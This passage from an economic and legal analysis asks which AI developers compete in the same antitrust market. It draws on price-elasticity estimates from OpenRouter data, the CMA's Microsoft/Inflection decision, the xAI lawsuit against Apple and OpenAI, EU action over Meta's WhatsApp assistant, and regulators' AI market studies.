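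Suppose that identical firms each maximise their own profit and that demand falls in a straight line as price rises. If only one firm raises its price by X, it loses X/M of its sales, which is 10 percent for a 5 percent rise at a 50 percent margin. Let R be the recapture rate, the fraction of those lost sales that go to other products in the group. If all the firms raise their prices by X together, the group loses (X/M)(1 − R) of its sales, which is below the critical loss whenever R is greater than X/(X + M).

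The 9.1 percent from the table is now also the minimum recapture rate. The group is a market if more than one in eleven of the sales a member loses would go to other members, or more than one in fifteen at a 70 percent margin. The three closed flagships could therefore pass the test even if most of their lost sales went to cheaper models, so a developer can be outside the market and still take a lot of business from those inside it.

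This shortcut depends on firms setting prices to maximise current profit, which AI developers may not be doing. They mostly charge the same price per token regardless of how many tokens a customer buys. The Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* interprets this as a sign that they are putting adoption and growth ahead of short-term profit. If a company keeps its price down to attract users, its margin is weak evidence of how those users would react to a price increase.

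### How sensitive AI customers are to price

The predicted loss has to be estimated from demand data. The most detailed public study is *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025). Its main data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can reach hundreds of models through one interface. It also uses company-level records from Microsoft's Azure cloud from July 2023 to June 2025. Two of the four authors work for Microsoft and a third is affiliated with Amazon, and both companies are on the candidate list.

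Several companies often host the same open-weight model at different prices, and Demirer and colleagues used these differences to estimate price sensitivity. They related each host's daily token sales of a model to its price, using 32,539 observations. Without controls for which model a host was selling, a 1 percent higher price was associated with 0.55 percent fewer tokens sold. When they compared hosts of the same model on the same day and accounted for each host's usual sales of that model, the figure was 1.11 percent, which is their preferred estimate of the price elasticity.

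Used directly in the test, that number implies that a 5 percent price rise would lose about 5.6 percent of sales, which is below the critical loss at margins of both 50 and 70 percent. The test would therefore treat one host's copy of one open model as a market of its own. That makes little sense, because more than twenty hosts serve some of these models.

The estimate probably understates how customers would react to a lasting price rise. A profit-maximising seller facing an elasticity of 1.11 would charge a margin of about 90 percent (1/1.11), which is hard to believe of companies selling identical models side by side. The estimate relies on day-to-day price changes, which many customers have no time to respond to. OpenRouter also chooses the host itself for some requests, so part of the measured response comes from its software rather than from customers. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge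 that they could not fully separate the effect of price on demand from that of demand on price. They made the estimate for a different purpose, to see whether cheaper AI would increase customers' total spending on it.

Even taken at face value, the estimate is too imprecise for the test. Its standard error of 0.22 gives a 95 percent range of roughly 0.7 to 1.5, so a 5 percent price rise would lose 3.4 to 7.7 percent of sales. At a 70 percent margin, the critical loss falls inside that range of losses.

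To decide whether open-weight models belong in the same market as closed flagships, an analyst needs the elasticity of demand for the closed flagships *as a group*. For a 5 percent price rise, the group is too narrow to be a market if that elasticity is above about 1.8 at a 50 percent margin, or 1.3 at a 70 percent margin. Demirer and colleagues do not estimate this elasticity, and it would be difficult to estimate from their data because closed-model prices rarely change. Weighted by use, they changed in 0.9 percent of weekly observations, compared with 10.5 percent for open models. New closed models also tend to launch at about the same price as the ones they replace.

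### Whether cheaper models belong in the market

Without that elasticity, the evidence on open-weight models is indirect. Demirer and colleagues find that open-weight models cost about 87 to 90 percent less than closed models with the same score on a general benchmark index. Even so, their share of OpenRouter's tokens was only about 25 percent in January 2025. It rose to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent by December.

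A customer who already pays eight or ten times as much for the same index score seems unlikely to leave over another 5 percent. This suggests that closed and open models are in separate markets, at least for many buyers. Those buyers may pay more because the index misses real differences in capability, or because they care about privacy, brand and customer support. But the test depends on the customers closest to leaving, and an average price gap doesn't show how many of them there are.

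Both could be true under the model behind the Toulouse School of Economics article. Customers who value AI little take the cheap open model, while those who value it highly stay with the premium closed one. Customers in between might leave or split their use between the two, so the closed developer does best by cutting prices for them. Open models would then hold down some of the closed developers' prices without winning the customers who value AI most.

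Susan Athey, a former chief antitrust economist at the Department of Justice, has suggested that two or three open models of high enough quality might be enough to constrain the closed ones. Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024) quote her in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, where they argue for a wider view of the market. They maintain that there is no single AI market and that for some purposes the substitute may not be AI at all. For instance, a company deciding whether to automate its translation could keep its human translators. The center argues against early intervention in AI, and wide markets help its case because they make each firm look less powerful. Counting human translators as a substitute would still require the same evidence on switching as any other proposed substitute.

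Price trends offer further, though weak, evidence that cheap models and flagships are in separate markets. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that prices halved about every 1.1 years for models costing less than $0.50 per million input tokens and every 1.55 years for mid-priced models. Flagships, at more than $5, showed no steady decline. If cheap models were close substitutes for flagships, their falling prices should have lowered flagship prices too. However, Du grouped the models by price, so a flagship that became much cheaper would no longer have counted as one. The curves also fit the data poorly, even for the cheapest group.

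Which developers count as substitutes may also depend on what customers use the models for. Models used for programming on OpenRouter averaged 0.51 on the benchmark index, and those used for translation averaged 0.32. The best models scored above 0.7 at the end of 2025. A market for translation would probably include many cheap models that a market for programming would leave out. Demirer and colleagues caution that their use categories are not antitrust markets.

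The Department of Justice would accept a market defined around one group of customers if sellers could charge that group more and its members couldn't avoid the higher price by buying through someone else. A developer with a single public price list can't easily charge programmers more than translators, but one that sells a separate coding product might be able to.

### Turnover and switching

The lead on OpenRouter changed several times in 2025. Anthropic's share of tokens peaked at about 50 percent early in the year, Google's reached just over 40 percent around midyear, and xAI gained quickly after releasing Grok Code Fast 1 in late August. By December the ten most used models accounted for about 60 percent of all tokens, and none of them had existed in February.

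Usage data from around model releases suggest that customers do not treat different developers' models as close substitutes. Demirer and colleagues tracked the use of leading models for 20 days before and after major launches. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok Code Fast 1 also became popular without any visible drop in the use of other developers' models.

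MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, a workshop report that discusses these results, calls it surprising that older models keep so many users on a platform where switching models is so easy. It suggests that trying a new model may be expensive, that customers may have built their software around a particular one, or that the models differ.

In a fast-growing market, the lead can change quickly with little switching, because the latest release picks up most of the new business while existing customers stay where they are. Its rivals lose sales they would otherwise have gained, but their use never falls, so comparing the weeks before and after a launch won't reveal the loss. The lack of a visible drop is therefore not good evidence that two developers don't compete. Customers might also respond differently to a launch than to a price rise.

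In the Azure records, the share of companies using only one model in a given month fell from more than 75 percent in mid-2023 to slightly more than half in mid-2025. But most companies that used several models still put over 90 percent of their use into one, a pattern Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure in that period came from OpenAI, so these figures provide little evidence about switching between developers.

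OpenRouter's data have their own bias, since its customers are disproportionately start-ups and programming accounts for nearly half of recent use. They also leave out chat services such as ChatGPT. The data are now a year old, a long time in a market where no model leads for more than a few months.

Among the twelve candidates, the study shows clear demand on OpenRouter for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, and smaller shares, between 1 and 10 percent, for Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. It does not show how many customers would switch between any two of these developers after a small price rise. An analyst who puts all eight in one market may well be right, but is relying on a judgement about the products that the test has not confirmed.

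### Free products and misleading prices

Many people use AI assistants for free, and a 5 percent increase would leave their price at zero. For free products, the European Commission may instead test a small but significant and lasting fall in quality. It did this in its Google Android case, when it considered whether phone makers, users and app developers would leave Android's app stores if those became slightly worse. For a free AI assistant, the fall in quality might be slower answers or a tighter limit on messages.

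When the Commission applies the quality test, it doesn't usually calculate whether the fall in quality would be profitable, and the EU's General Court has accepted that it need not specify the exact size of that fall. The test is still a disciplined way to think about which services users would move to.

The test can also mislead if it starts from the wrong price. A monopolist raises its price until any further rise would drive away too many customers to be profitable. At that price, customers may switch to products they would not consider at a competitive price, which makes the market look wider than it is. Lawyers call this the cellophane fallacy, after a 1956 US Supreme Court case in which du Pont, which made cellophane, appeared to compete with makers of other wrapping materials.

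In a merger case, authorities can usually start from today's price, because they want to know whether the merger would make things worse. Measuring AI's existing concentration is more like investigating a dominant firm. In those investigations, the European Commission may start from an estimate of the competitive price or rely on other evidence. If flagship prices are already too high, customers may be switching to DeepSeek because of the flagship developers' market power, and counting DeepSeek as a full competitor would hide that power.

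The opposite mistake is at least as likely in AI. If developers keep their prices below the most profitable level in order to grow, each could raise its price by 5 percent and make more money, even if the others did not raise theirs. Each developer's models would then appear to be a separate market, and the analyst would conclude that each developer was a monopoly even though they were competing fiercely for users.

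### New entrants and competition in research

When a product's price rises, other companies might start making it, just as customers might switch away from it. American authorities consider this response by other companies only after they have defined the market. The European Commission will widen a market on these grounds only if most suppliers could switch production quickly and at little extra cost. It did so for stainless steel, because manufacturers could make different grades on the same equipment, even though customers couldn't use one grade in place of another. The CMA also takes a narrower approach to switching by suppliers than it did before 2021, according to Freshfields.

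The steel example fits AI models poorly. A frontier developer can fairly easily release a smaller, cheaper model, but a company that makes only small models can't produce a frontier one without a large investment and a long training run. Because switching is easy in only one direction, it wouldn't justify putting both kinds of model in the same market.

A company that could enter a market only after a large investment is a potential competitor, and the Commission does not count its current sales of other products in that market. When it reviewed a merger between the office suppliers Staples and Office Depot, it considered whether Amazon might start competing for contracts with businesses, but did not count Amazon's retail sales when calculating market shares. Microsoft and Amazon could be in a similar position in AI. Their own models count in a frontier market only if customers see them as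 substitutes for the flagship models, however much computing power the two companies own.

In a paper for the OECD, the CMA divides potential competition into two kinds. A merger can remove future competition, the rivalry that would have begun once a new firm entered the market. It can also remove dynamic competition, the effort firms are already making to win future sales. Dynamic competition is probably the idea in merger review closest to an AI race, because it concerns what companies do before they have anything to sell.

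Authorities can also define a market around products that don't exist yet. When a merger threatens innovation, the Department of Justice may define the market by the products that the research would create if it succeeded. The European Commission does this for "pipeline products", such as a drug in clinical trials, when it can see which existing products they would replace. A flagship model in training would probably qualify, since its likely customers are those of the current flagship.

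When research is at too early a stage to have a definite product, the Commission looks for the boundaries within which companies compete to innovate. In its review of the merger between the chemical companies Dow and DuPont, it grouped research by combinations of crop and pest. It considers evidence such as the aims and scale of the research, the teams' specialisms and the results of their past work. An analyst could consider the same evidence for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, without knowing what they would eventually sell.

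### Why the market and the race can have different members

The hypothetical monopolist test, in its ordinary form, identifies which developers constrain today's sales. A developer whose models are a year behind could easily be included. It belongs in the market if its low prices would draw enough routine work away from the flagship models, even if it is too far behind to count as one of the N competitors in a race model.

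The test leaves out a laboratory with no product, even if its research is ahead of everyone else's, because it has no customers to gain or lose when prices rise. The test also misses the stronger models that some developers keep for their own use, so a developer that looks average judged by its public models could be well ahead in private.

Open weights make it harder to say which company is the competitor. If customers leave OpenAI for a DeepSeek model, the payment may go to an independent host that has never trained a model. DeepSeek's model would then hold down OpenAI's price even though DeepSeek earned nothing from the sale. Open weights also make the hypothetical monopolist harder to imagine, because customers who have already downloaded the weights can run the model themselves whatever the monopolist charges.

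Markets have geographical limits too. The Department of Justice lists regulation, language and trade barriers among the reasons customers in one place might not buy from suppliers in another. If an American and a Chinese developer can't sell to each other's customers, they could be in separate markets. They could still be racing each other, and their governments might care about that race more than any other.

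The result can depend on which developer the analyst starts with. The European Commission notes that one firm may constrain another but not the reverse. In one Austrian merger case, it started from mobile data and found that fixed internet access was a limited substitute. In a later one, it put fixed and mobile access in the same market for households. In AI, a customer using a flagship model for simple tasks might switch to a cheap model after a 5 percent price rise, but a customer of the cheap model would be unlikely to respond to the same rise by switching to a flagship at many times the price. DeepSeek could therefore be in the market defined around OpenAI even if OpenAI is not in the market defined around DeepSeek.

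Some of the evidence that authorities collect would also be useful for a race model. The European Commission looks at internal documents to see which rivals a company monitors and plans around. A memo showing that a laboratory moved up a training run because of a competitor's progress would be good evidence that the two were racing, even if they shared no customers.

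## How merger decisions and lawsuits have drawn AI markets

Authorities and courts have had to decide several times which AI products compete. One of the most detailed published examples is the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). Inflection was a start-up that trained its own foundation models and offered a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024, Microsoft hired almost all of its staff, including co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Microsoft also paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology but did not buy the company. The CMA treated the deal as a merger because the team could continue Inflection's work inside Microsoft, and cleared it in September.

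### The markets in Microsoft/Inflection

The CMA considered separate markets for consumer chatbots and for foundation models. A chatbot runs on a foundation model, but a company usually has to tune the model and add safeguards before the public can use it. Consumers are unlikely to do that work themselves, so for them a bare model is no substitute for a chatbot. This reasoning follows the hypothetical monopolist test, but without the calculation.

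The CMA also separated consumer chatbots from business chatbots, which suppliers tailor to a business's needs and normally charge for. It kept this distinction even though some people use free chatbots at work. It did not decide whether to divide foundation models in the same way, because Microsoft and Inflection overlapped only in models for business customers.

The CMA thinks there is often no "bright line" around a market when products differ as much as these do, so it prefers to place each rival on a scale from strong to weak constraint. A firm outside the market may matter more than one inside it. This makes it harder to draw up a list of competitors, but it suggests recording how strongly each developer constrains the others as well as whether it is in the market.

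Nobody tested these boundaries very hard, because the CMA found no competition problem under any plausible market definition and so didn't have to choose one. An analyst who cites the decision as evidence that foundation models form a single global market is relying on a working assumption.

The CMA treated both markets as global because developers mostly offer the same products everywhere. But some of Inflection's competitors told the CMA that they did not supply places under US embargo. In a footnote, the CMA accepted that the global market might exclude providers or activities there, because competition may work differently for geopolitical reasons. It thought including them would make no material difference to this case.

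The footnote does not name the countries. China faces American export controls but not a general embargo, so the footnote only weakly supports leaving out DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. The CMA did not have to decide whether Chinese developers belong in the market, and none of their chatbots appeared in its data.

### A legal threshold is not a market

Before it could assess the deal, the CMA had to show that it had jurisdiction. One way to do so is the share-of-supply test, which requires that the merging firms together supply at least 25 percent of some type of goods or services in the UK and that the merger add to that share. The CMA can describe the goods or services in any reasonable way, even if they don't form an economic market, and can use any measure of share it considers appropriate.

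The CMA chose visits to chatbot websites from the UK in February 2024, as estimated by SimilarWeb, a company that measures web traffic. By this measure, Microsoft's combined share was 60 to 70 percent, of which Inflection contributed 0 to 5 percent. (The CMA published ranges to protect confidential figures.)

Nearly all of that share belonged to ChatGPT, which the CMA counted as Microsoft's because of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. Microsoft's own chatbot, Copilot, had 0 to 5 percent, so Copilot and Pi together had at most 10 percent. Without ChatGPT, the deal would not have met the test on this measure.

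SimilarWeb's figures covered only fourteen chatbots, but the CMA concluded that the missing ones were very unlikely to change the answer. To bring a share of 60 to 70 percent down to 25 percent, the missing chatbots would have needed 1.4 to 1.8 times as many visits as all fourteen combined.

A rough measure was enough for this purpose because the result was far above the threshold. The figure measures visits to certain websites in one country in one month, and it comes from a test of whether the CMA may review a deal. Quoting it as Microsoft's share of the AI market would therefore be a mistake.

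### Counting web visits

The CMA used the same data more cautiously when it assessed competition. The ranges below are shares of UK visits to the fourteen chatbots.

| Chatbot | February 2024 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 60–70% | 50–60% |
| Gemini/Bard (Google) | 10–20% | 10–20% |
| Character.ai | 5–10% | 5–10% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 0–5% | 5–10% |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 0–5% | 0–5% |
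| Pi (Inflection) | 0–5% | 0–5% |
| Grok (xAI) | 0–5% | 0–5% |
| Le Chat (Mistral) | 0–5% | 0–5% |
| Six others, each | 0–5% | 0–5% |

Microsoft supplied these figures at the CMA's request and then argued against using them. SimilarWeb counts only website visits, so it misses people who use a chatbot's mobile app or use Copilot inside Microsoft's office software. It also misses services that other companies build on an existing assistant, and it handles chatbots with several web addresses badly. Microsoft had picked the fourteen chatbots on what it called an ad hoc basis and said the list was not exhaustive.

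Microsoft also objected to treating chatbots as a separate market. It argued that many AI products have a chat window without being chatbots, so such a market was artificial and ignored much of the competition. It also argued that current market shares would be a poor guide to future ones because the industry is so young.

The CMA accepted much of this. It said that its share figures had "material limitations" and used them only as a rough guide to Inflection's size and growth. It had also collected monthly active user figures, which would have included mobile app users, but it could not calculate shares from them because some important companies were missing.

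Microsoft was right that the table leaves out apps, and the omission probably affects some developers far more than others, since a company that builds its assistant into software people already use needs few website visits. The bigger problem for an analyst of frontier developers is that the table is a poor guide to which developers are at the frontier. In February 2024, Character.ai, whose users mostly chat with fictional characters, was ahead of Claude, and Grok and Le Chat fell in the same band as NovelAI, a tool for writing fiction. Only six of the twelve candidates appear. The table is missing Amazon, the four Chinese developers and Meta, whose assistant was not yet available in the UK.

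Web visits are a poor measure of who trains the best models, though they may be a fair measure of who has the public's attention. The CMA calculated no shares for foundation models, which are much closer to what a race model describes, and relied instead on documents and on what rivals and customers said.

### Why comparable capability was not enough

The CMA accepted that Pi's general intelligence and accuracy were broadly comparable to those of many competitors. Inflection reported similar results on common benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Its model also cost less to train and run than some leading ones. Pi stood out for its emotional intelligence, meaning its ability to respond to a user's feelings in a natural, supportive way.

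Even so, the CMA concluded that Inflection was not a material constraint on Microsoft, OpenAI or other developers. Pi ranked tenth of the fourteen chatbots, far behind the ninth. Its traffic hardly grew in early 2024, while many rivals' traffic grew quickly.

Microsoft's internal documents supported the same conclusion. They seldom mentioned Inflection, and the CMA found no evidence that Microsoft was reacting to Inflection's plans. Microsoft did regularly compare its products with those of other companies, whose names the CMA redacted.

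Another set of documents, whose owner the CMA also concealed, matters more for a race model. A few of them, from between late 2022 and mid-2023, described Inflection as a potential competitor in artificial general intelligence. Later ones tended to stress how Inflection differed from the company that wrote them. Inflection may therefore have counted as a rival in the race for a few months, and stopped being one well before Microsoft hired its staff.

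The CMA also asked competing developers about Inflection. Some called it one of many companies in AI, and others didn't know enough about it to comment. When asked to name the top chatbots and model developers in the UK, competitors most often mentioned OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. The CMA's question had already named OpenAI, Microsoft and Inflection, so the other four are better evidence of what people in the industry thought unprompted. Too few competitors gave scores for the CMA to average them.

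Customers provided little evidence because Inflection had only just begun approaching businesses. One potential customer had considered testing Inflection's model but noted that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could offer a comparable personality. Another found nothing that made Inflection stand out. The model's emotional intelligence was real, but the larger developers could copy it if it proved popular.

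The benchmark results may also have been less equal than they appeared. One competitor pointed out that Inflection had measured its own performance and published only a limited set of results, and that newer models had since matched or beaten those results.

The decision is fairly strong evidence about Inflection's products, because the CMA would normally have opened a deeper investigation if it had seen even a realistic prospect that the deal would substantially reduce competition. It is weaker evidence about Inflection as a competitor in a race. Microsoft wanted Inflection's people, and told the CMA that it had no interest in a second chatbot or in Pi's users. The CMA considered a development team the core of any business that builds foundation models.

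The CMA considered whether that team could have made Inflection a stronger competitor later. It thought this unlikely, given the difficulties Inflection had already met. The published decision leaves out most of the description of those difficulties, so an outside analyst can't easily judge whether they would also have kept Inflection from building a frontier model.

### xAI and X Corp. against Apple and OpenAI

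Two of Elon Musk's companies, X Corp. and xAI, have asked an American court to recognise a similar market. Their *Complaint* (2025), filed that August, alleges that OpenAI has a monopoly in generative AI chatbots in the United States, with at least 80 percent of the market, and that xAI's Grok has never had more than a few percent. It also alleges that Apple has a monopoly in smartphones.

The dispute is about a deal, announced in June 2024, under which Apple built ChatGPT into the iPhone. iPhone owners can still download Grok, but only ChatGPT can answer questions they ask through Siri, Apple's voice assistant. X Corp. and xAI say that the deal is exclusive and that Apple turned down xAI's request for the same treatment.

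Their market excludes Apple. They describe Siri as a chatbot but not a generative one, and they say Apple has no plans to offer a generative chatbot to the public. Apple matters in the case because it controls how chatbots reach iPhone users, and counting it as a chatbot competitor would miss that.

The 80 percent figure calls for some caution. The companies do not specify in their introduction whether it counts visits, users or questions. It is well above ChatGPT's 50 to 60 percent of UK visits in April 2024, but the country, the year and perhaps the measure are different. The plaintiffs also have an obvious interest in a high number, since a monopoly claim needs a high market share and a narrow market definition helps to produce one. Microsoft, which wanted to appear small to the CMA, argued that chatbots were too narrow a market. Market definitions from either side of a case are best treated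 as arguments.

Grok's position seems similar to Pi's. According to X Corp. and xAI, independent rankings consistently put Grok among the most intelligent chatbots, yet few people use it. The CMA concluded that Pi had few users because it offered little that rivals couldn't match, but the plaintiffs say Apple and OpenAI shut Grok out.

Market shares can't show which explanation is right. If the plaintiffs are correct, Grok's small share is the harm they allege. An analyst who left xAI out of the set because it had few users would then be treating that harm as proof that xAI was never much of a competitor.

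The companies also argue that the chatbot market affects the race, because more users send more prompts, which developers can use to improve their models and attract still more users. If this effect is large, the iPhone deal could influence who stays at the frontier, and consumer market share would belong in a race model. The evidence is mixed at best. Claude had no more than 10 percent of UK chatbot visits in early 2024, yet about a year later Anthropic had around half of the tokens on OpenRouter, according to Demirer and colleagues. Anthropic evidently didn't need a mass-market chatbot to reach the frontier, although having one might still help.

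Apple and OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. They denied that their agreement was exclusive, and Apple said it intended to work with other chatbot makers. Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the case in late 2025. At that stage an American judge assumes the facts in a complaint are true, so Pittman let the case proceed without endorsing the alleged market.

In September 2026, Musk's companies resolved their claims against Apple but continued their case against OpenAI (Katz, 2026, *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*). The settlement terms are secret, even from OpenAI. The court ruled that they were not relevant to the remaining claims, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*.

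The case against OpenAI is due to go before a jury in Fort Worth in March 2027, according to *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026) from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The jury may have to decide whether a market for generative AI chatbots exists. Both that market and the 80 percent figure remain allegations.

### Meta's assistant in WhatsApp

European authorities have been looking at a similar problem, in which a company controls a way of reaching users and also offers its own AI assistant. *Reaching tipping point*, an analysis by the law firm Hausfeld, reports that in October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses, banning other companies' general-purpose AI assistants. This left Meta AI as the only one available on WhatsApp. In March 2026, Meta let its rivals back in for a fee.

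The European Commission (2026) responded in June by ordering Meta to restore access while it investigates. The order covers free service messages and can last until June 2029. Meta said it would appeal. In *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, Chan (2026) quotes Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, calling the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors".

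The Commission's decision concerns two markets, according to Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform*. In the market for general-purpose AI assistants, the Commission fears serious and irreparable harm to competition. In the market for consumer communication apps across the European Economic Area, it considers Meta dominant "at first sight". The order is based on Meta's power in messaging, so the Commission did not need to show that Meta AI was popular or that the model behind it was good.

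"General-purpose" excludes assistants with a narrow job, such as a shop's customer-service bot, but it still covers assistants from companies that would not be counted as frontier developers. According to GDN Online, the complaints behind the case came from the developer of an assistant called Poke, a French start-up called Agentik and a Spanish rival. None of them is on the candidate list. Meta's reply focused instead on OpenAI, which it said would now get a paid product for free. All of these companies can fairly be described as Meta's competitors in a market for assistants, but only OpenAI would be an obvious choice in an analysis of the race to build the most capable model.

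Italy's competition authority had opened a case in July 2025 over Meta's pre-installation of Meta AI in WhatsApp. It too alleged that WhatsApp was dominant in consumer communications apps, so the two authorities used much the same market for messaging. It later extended the case to the ban on rival assistants and imposed temporary measures of its own, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*.

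The European Commission still has to prove its case in full. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, another law firm's analysis, singles out the questions of whether rival assistants need WhatsApp or merely find it attractive, and whether losing access to it eliminates effective competition. Steptoe also notes that in 2001 a court suspended similar temporary measures against the data company IMS Health within a few months, and the Commission eventually withdrew them.

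In the full decision, published in October 2026, the Commission rejected Meta's argument that rivals could do without WhatsApp, according to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. A developer with a strong app and hundreds of millions of users would probably suffer less from losing WhatsApp than Agentik would, so whether rivals can do without it may depend on which competitors the Commission has in mind.

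### Rules that reach beyond the market

An authority can regulate an AI product without assigning it to a market. In July 2026, the European Commission used the Digital Markets Act to tell Google how to give rival AI assistants fair conditions on Android phones, as Hausfeld describes. The Act is an EU law that lists types of service and places duties on the largest companies that provide them. Virtual assistants are on the list, but the Commission had not designated any by September, according to *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed* (Constantin, 2026). The Act's designations therefore did not identify any important AI assistants at that point.

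The American case against Google over internet search is similar. In 2024, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search services and in the text advertisements shown with search results. When Mehta chose the remedies in September 2025, chatbots had not come close to replacing search engines. He nevertheless barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app, so that it could not use the tactics in AI that it had used in search.

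The Google ruling therefore supports treating chatbots as a threat to search, which is a weaker claim than saying they compete in the same market today. An analyst could likewise list potential entrants to the frontier group separately, instead of classifying each one as inside or outside it.

### Collecting evidence of closeness

The Inflection decision is most useful for its evidence on how closely firms compete. The CMA looked at which firms monitored each other and found that Inflection monitored a range of competitors, few of which paid it much attention. The CMA called this kind of relationship an asymmetric constraint. For a race model, the useful evidence is whom the leaders monitor.

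Lawsuits sometimes make evidence of this kind public. X Corp. and xAI cite testimony by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google failed to get an agreement with Apple because Apple had chosen ChatGPT. They say that Anthropic also competed for the deal and lost. A large customer that considers OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for the same job treats them as alternatives, at least for that job. This is stronger evidence that they compete than a general statement that all three make chatbots. Apple's refusal of xAI is harder to interpret because the court has not yet heard the claim that the refusal was anticompetitive.

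Interviews with developers and customers would also help, preferably with questions that don't suggest any names. The answers should be dated. The fourteen chatbots on the CMA's early 2024 list included no Chinese ones, but the following year DeepSeek had clear demand on OpenRouter. An analyst who in early 2024 asked only whom people were watching might easily have left DeepSeek out.

An analyst can use benchmarks to choose which developers to examine. Inflection's reported scores would have passed a reasonable capability test in March 2024. But it showed no real effect on rivals or customers, so including it in a study of market power would have added very little. In a race model, an analyst could have included it until its team left, provided it had the money and computing power to train a better model. After Microsoft hired nearly all of that team, Inflection's old scores no longer justified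 including what remained of the company, and there was a better case for including Microsoft.

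## What regulators' AI market studies say about who competes

A market study is an inquiry that a competition authority opens to learn how an industry works and where competition might fail, rather than to review a merger or punish an offence. The authority can therefore examine the whole supply chain instead of just the two companies in a deal, and it does not have to define the market's exact boundaries.

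Much of the evidence in these studies comes from people who volunteer it. The CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023) drew on contact with more than 70 developers, business customers, academics and others. Japan's Fair Trade Commission collected 712 comments and held roughly 50 interviews for its study of generative AI, according to its note for the OECD's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025). No one stands to lose a case over the findings, so they get less hostile scrutiny than they would in court.

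### Chips, cloud, models and applications

Market studies usually divide AI into layers. Japan's study has three: infrastructure, models and applications. The Competition Commission of India's *Market study on Artificial Intelligence and Competition* has eight. The table uses the five layers from the OECD's 2026 policy brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*. The example firms come from the British, Indian and OECD studies.

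| Layer | Example firms | A risk the OECD sees |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, AMD, Intel | Everyone depends on a few suppliers |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Cloud companies favour their own AI |
| Data | Google, Microsoft, Scale AI | Exclusive deals shut rivals out |
| Foundation models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | Leaders learn faster and stay ahead |
| Applications | Microsoft, Salesforce, Duolingo | Defaults and bundles lock users in |

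Two companies can be rivals in one layer and partners in another. In April 2024, Amazon's Bedrock service offered Amazon's own Titan models alongside Anthropic's Claude 3 and models from Meta and Mistral, according to the CMA's *AI Foundation Models Technical update report* (2024). Amazon was competing with Anthropic's models while selling access to them. By contrast, Duolingo, which built features on GPT-4, was only a customer of OpenAI.

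The Indian study also classes training a foundation model as upstream and adapting one as downstream, as the law firm TTA's *Competition, October 2025* (2025) explains. This distinction makes a big difference to the count in India, because very few of the AI start-ups surveyed would qualify as frontier developers. About 67 percent of them mainly build applications, and 76 percent build with open-source technology.

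In a race model, all the competitors are in the model layer. The chip and cloud layers still matter because they affect who can afford to stay in the race, and because a company strong in either layer could enter the race.

### Britain's first attempt at a list

The CMA began its review in May 2023 and published it that September, when GPT-4 was the leading model. To show who was developing foundation models, it used a Stanford University list, current to 16 August, of 160 models under about 50 headings.

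Counting those headings is a poor way to count competitors. EleutherAI, a research group, appears under two slightly different spellings, and Google and DeepMind have separate entries despite having the same parent company. Universities and joint projects also have their own headings. Only five of the twelve candidates appear: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Zhipu, whose current models carry the GLM name, does not appear, although GLM-130B is listed under Tsinghua University.

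Counting models instead of developers would be a worse way to identify frontier competitors. Google and DeepMind together had 51 of the 160 models on the list, or 32 percent, and Anthropic had four. OpenAI's 18 included a tool for detecting toxic text, which would count the same as GPT-4. The list also mixed language models with models for images, music and protein structures.

The CMA did not claim that the list identified the leaders. It had looked for systematic data on usage, users or revenue and found none, so it compared some of the models on four benchmarks. GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2 scored highest, but many scores were missing, and developers had run the same test in different ways. On one benchmark, OpenAI gave GPT-4 ten worked examples before each question, while Google gave PaLM 2 only one.

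### What it took to enter

The review's evidence on entry is less dated than its list. A new developer needed computing power, data, skilled staff and money. Estimated computing costs for training ranged from about $4 million for Meta's original LLaMA to $100 million for a much larger model by Microsoft and Nvidia. Some developers said a partnership with a cloud company was necessary, but only a few had secured one. Those who reserved computing capacity in the ordinary way could wait six to nine months for it.

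Adapting an existing model was far cheaper. Researchers had turned LLaMA into the chatbots Koala, Vicuna and Alpaca for between $100 and $600 each. This made it easy to join the industry but no easier to reach the frontier, and entrants who took this route depended on Meta or another developer continuing to release strong models.

The CMA also asked whether a developer needs cutting-edge performance to compete. In many markets it does not. A small model can sort customer reviews well enough, and a model specialised in managing customer relationships might do that job better than the most advanced general-purpose model.

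Fundraising was a weak guide to which developers would last. The review reported that Inflection and Anthropic had each raised $1.5 billion. Six months later, Microsoft had hired nearly all of Inflection's staff, while Anthropic had just released a model that it said beat GPT-4.

### The three risks of 2024

By its update in April 2024, the CMA could point to more than 330 known foundation models, about twice as many as in its first report. GPT-4 was still widely regarded as a leader, but Google and Anthropic both reported beating it on several benchmarks. The CMA was nevertheless more worried than before, and set out three risks:

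1. Companies that control computing power, data or expertise could keep them from rivals.
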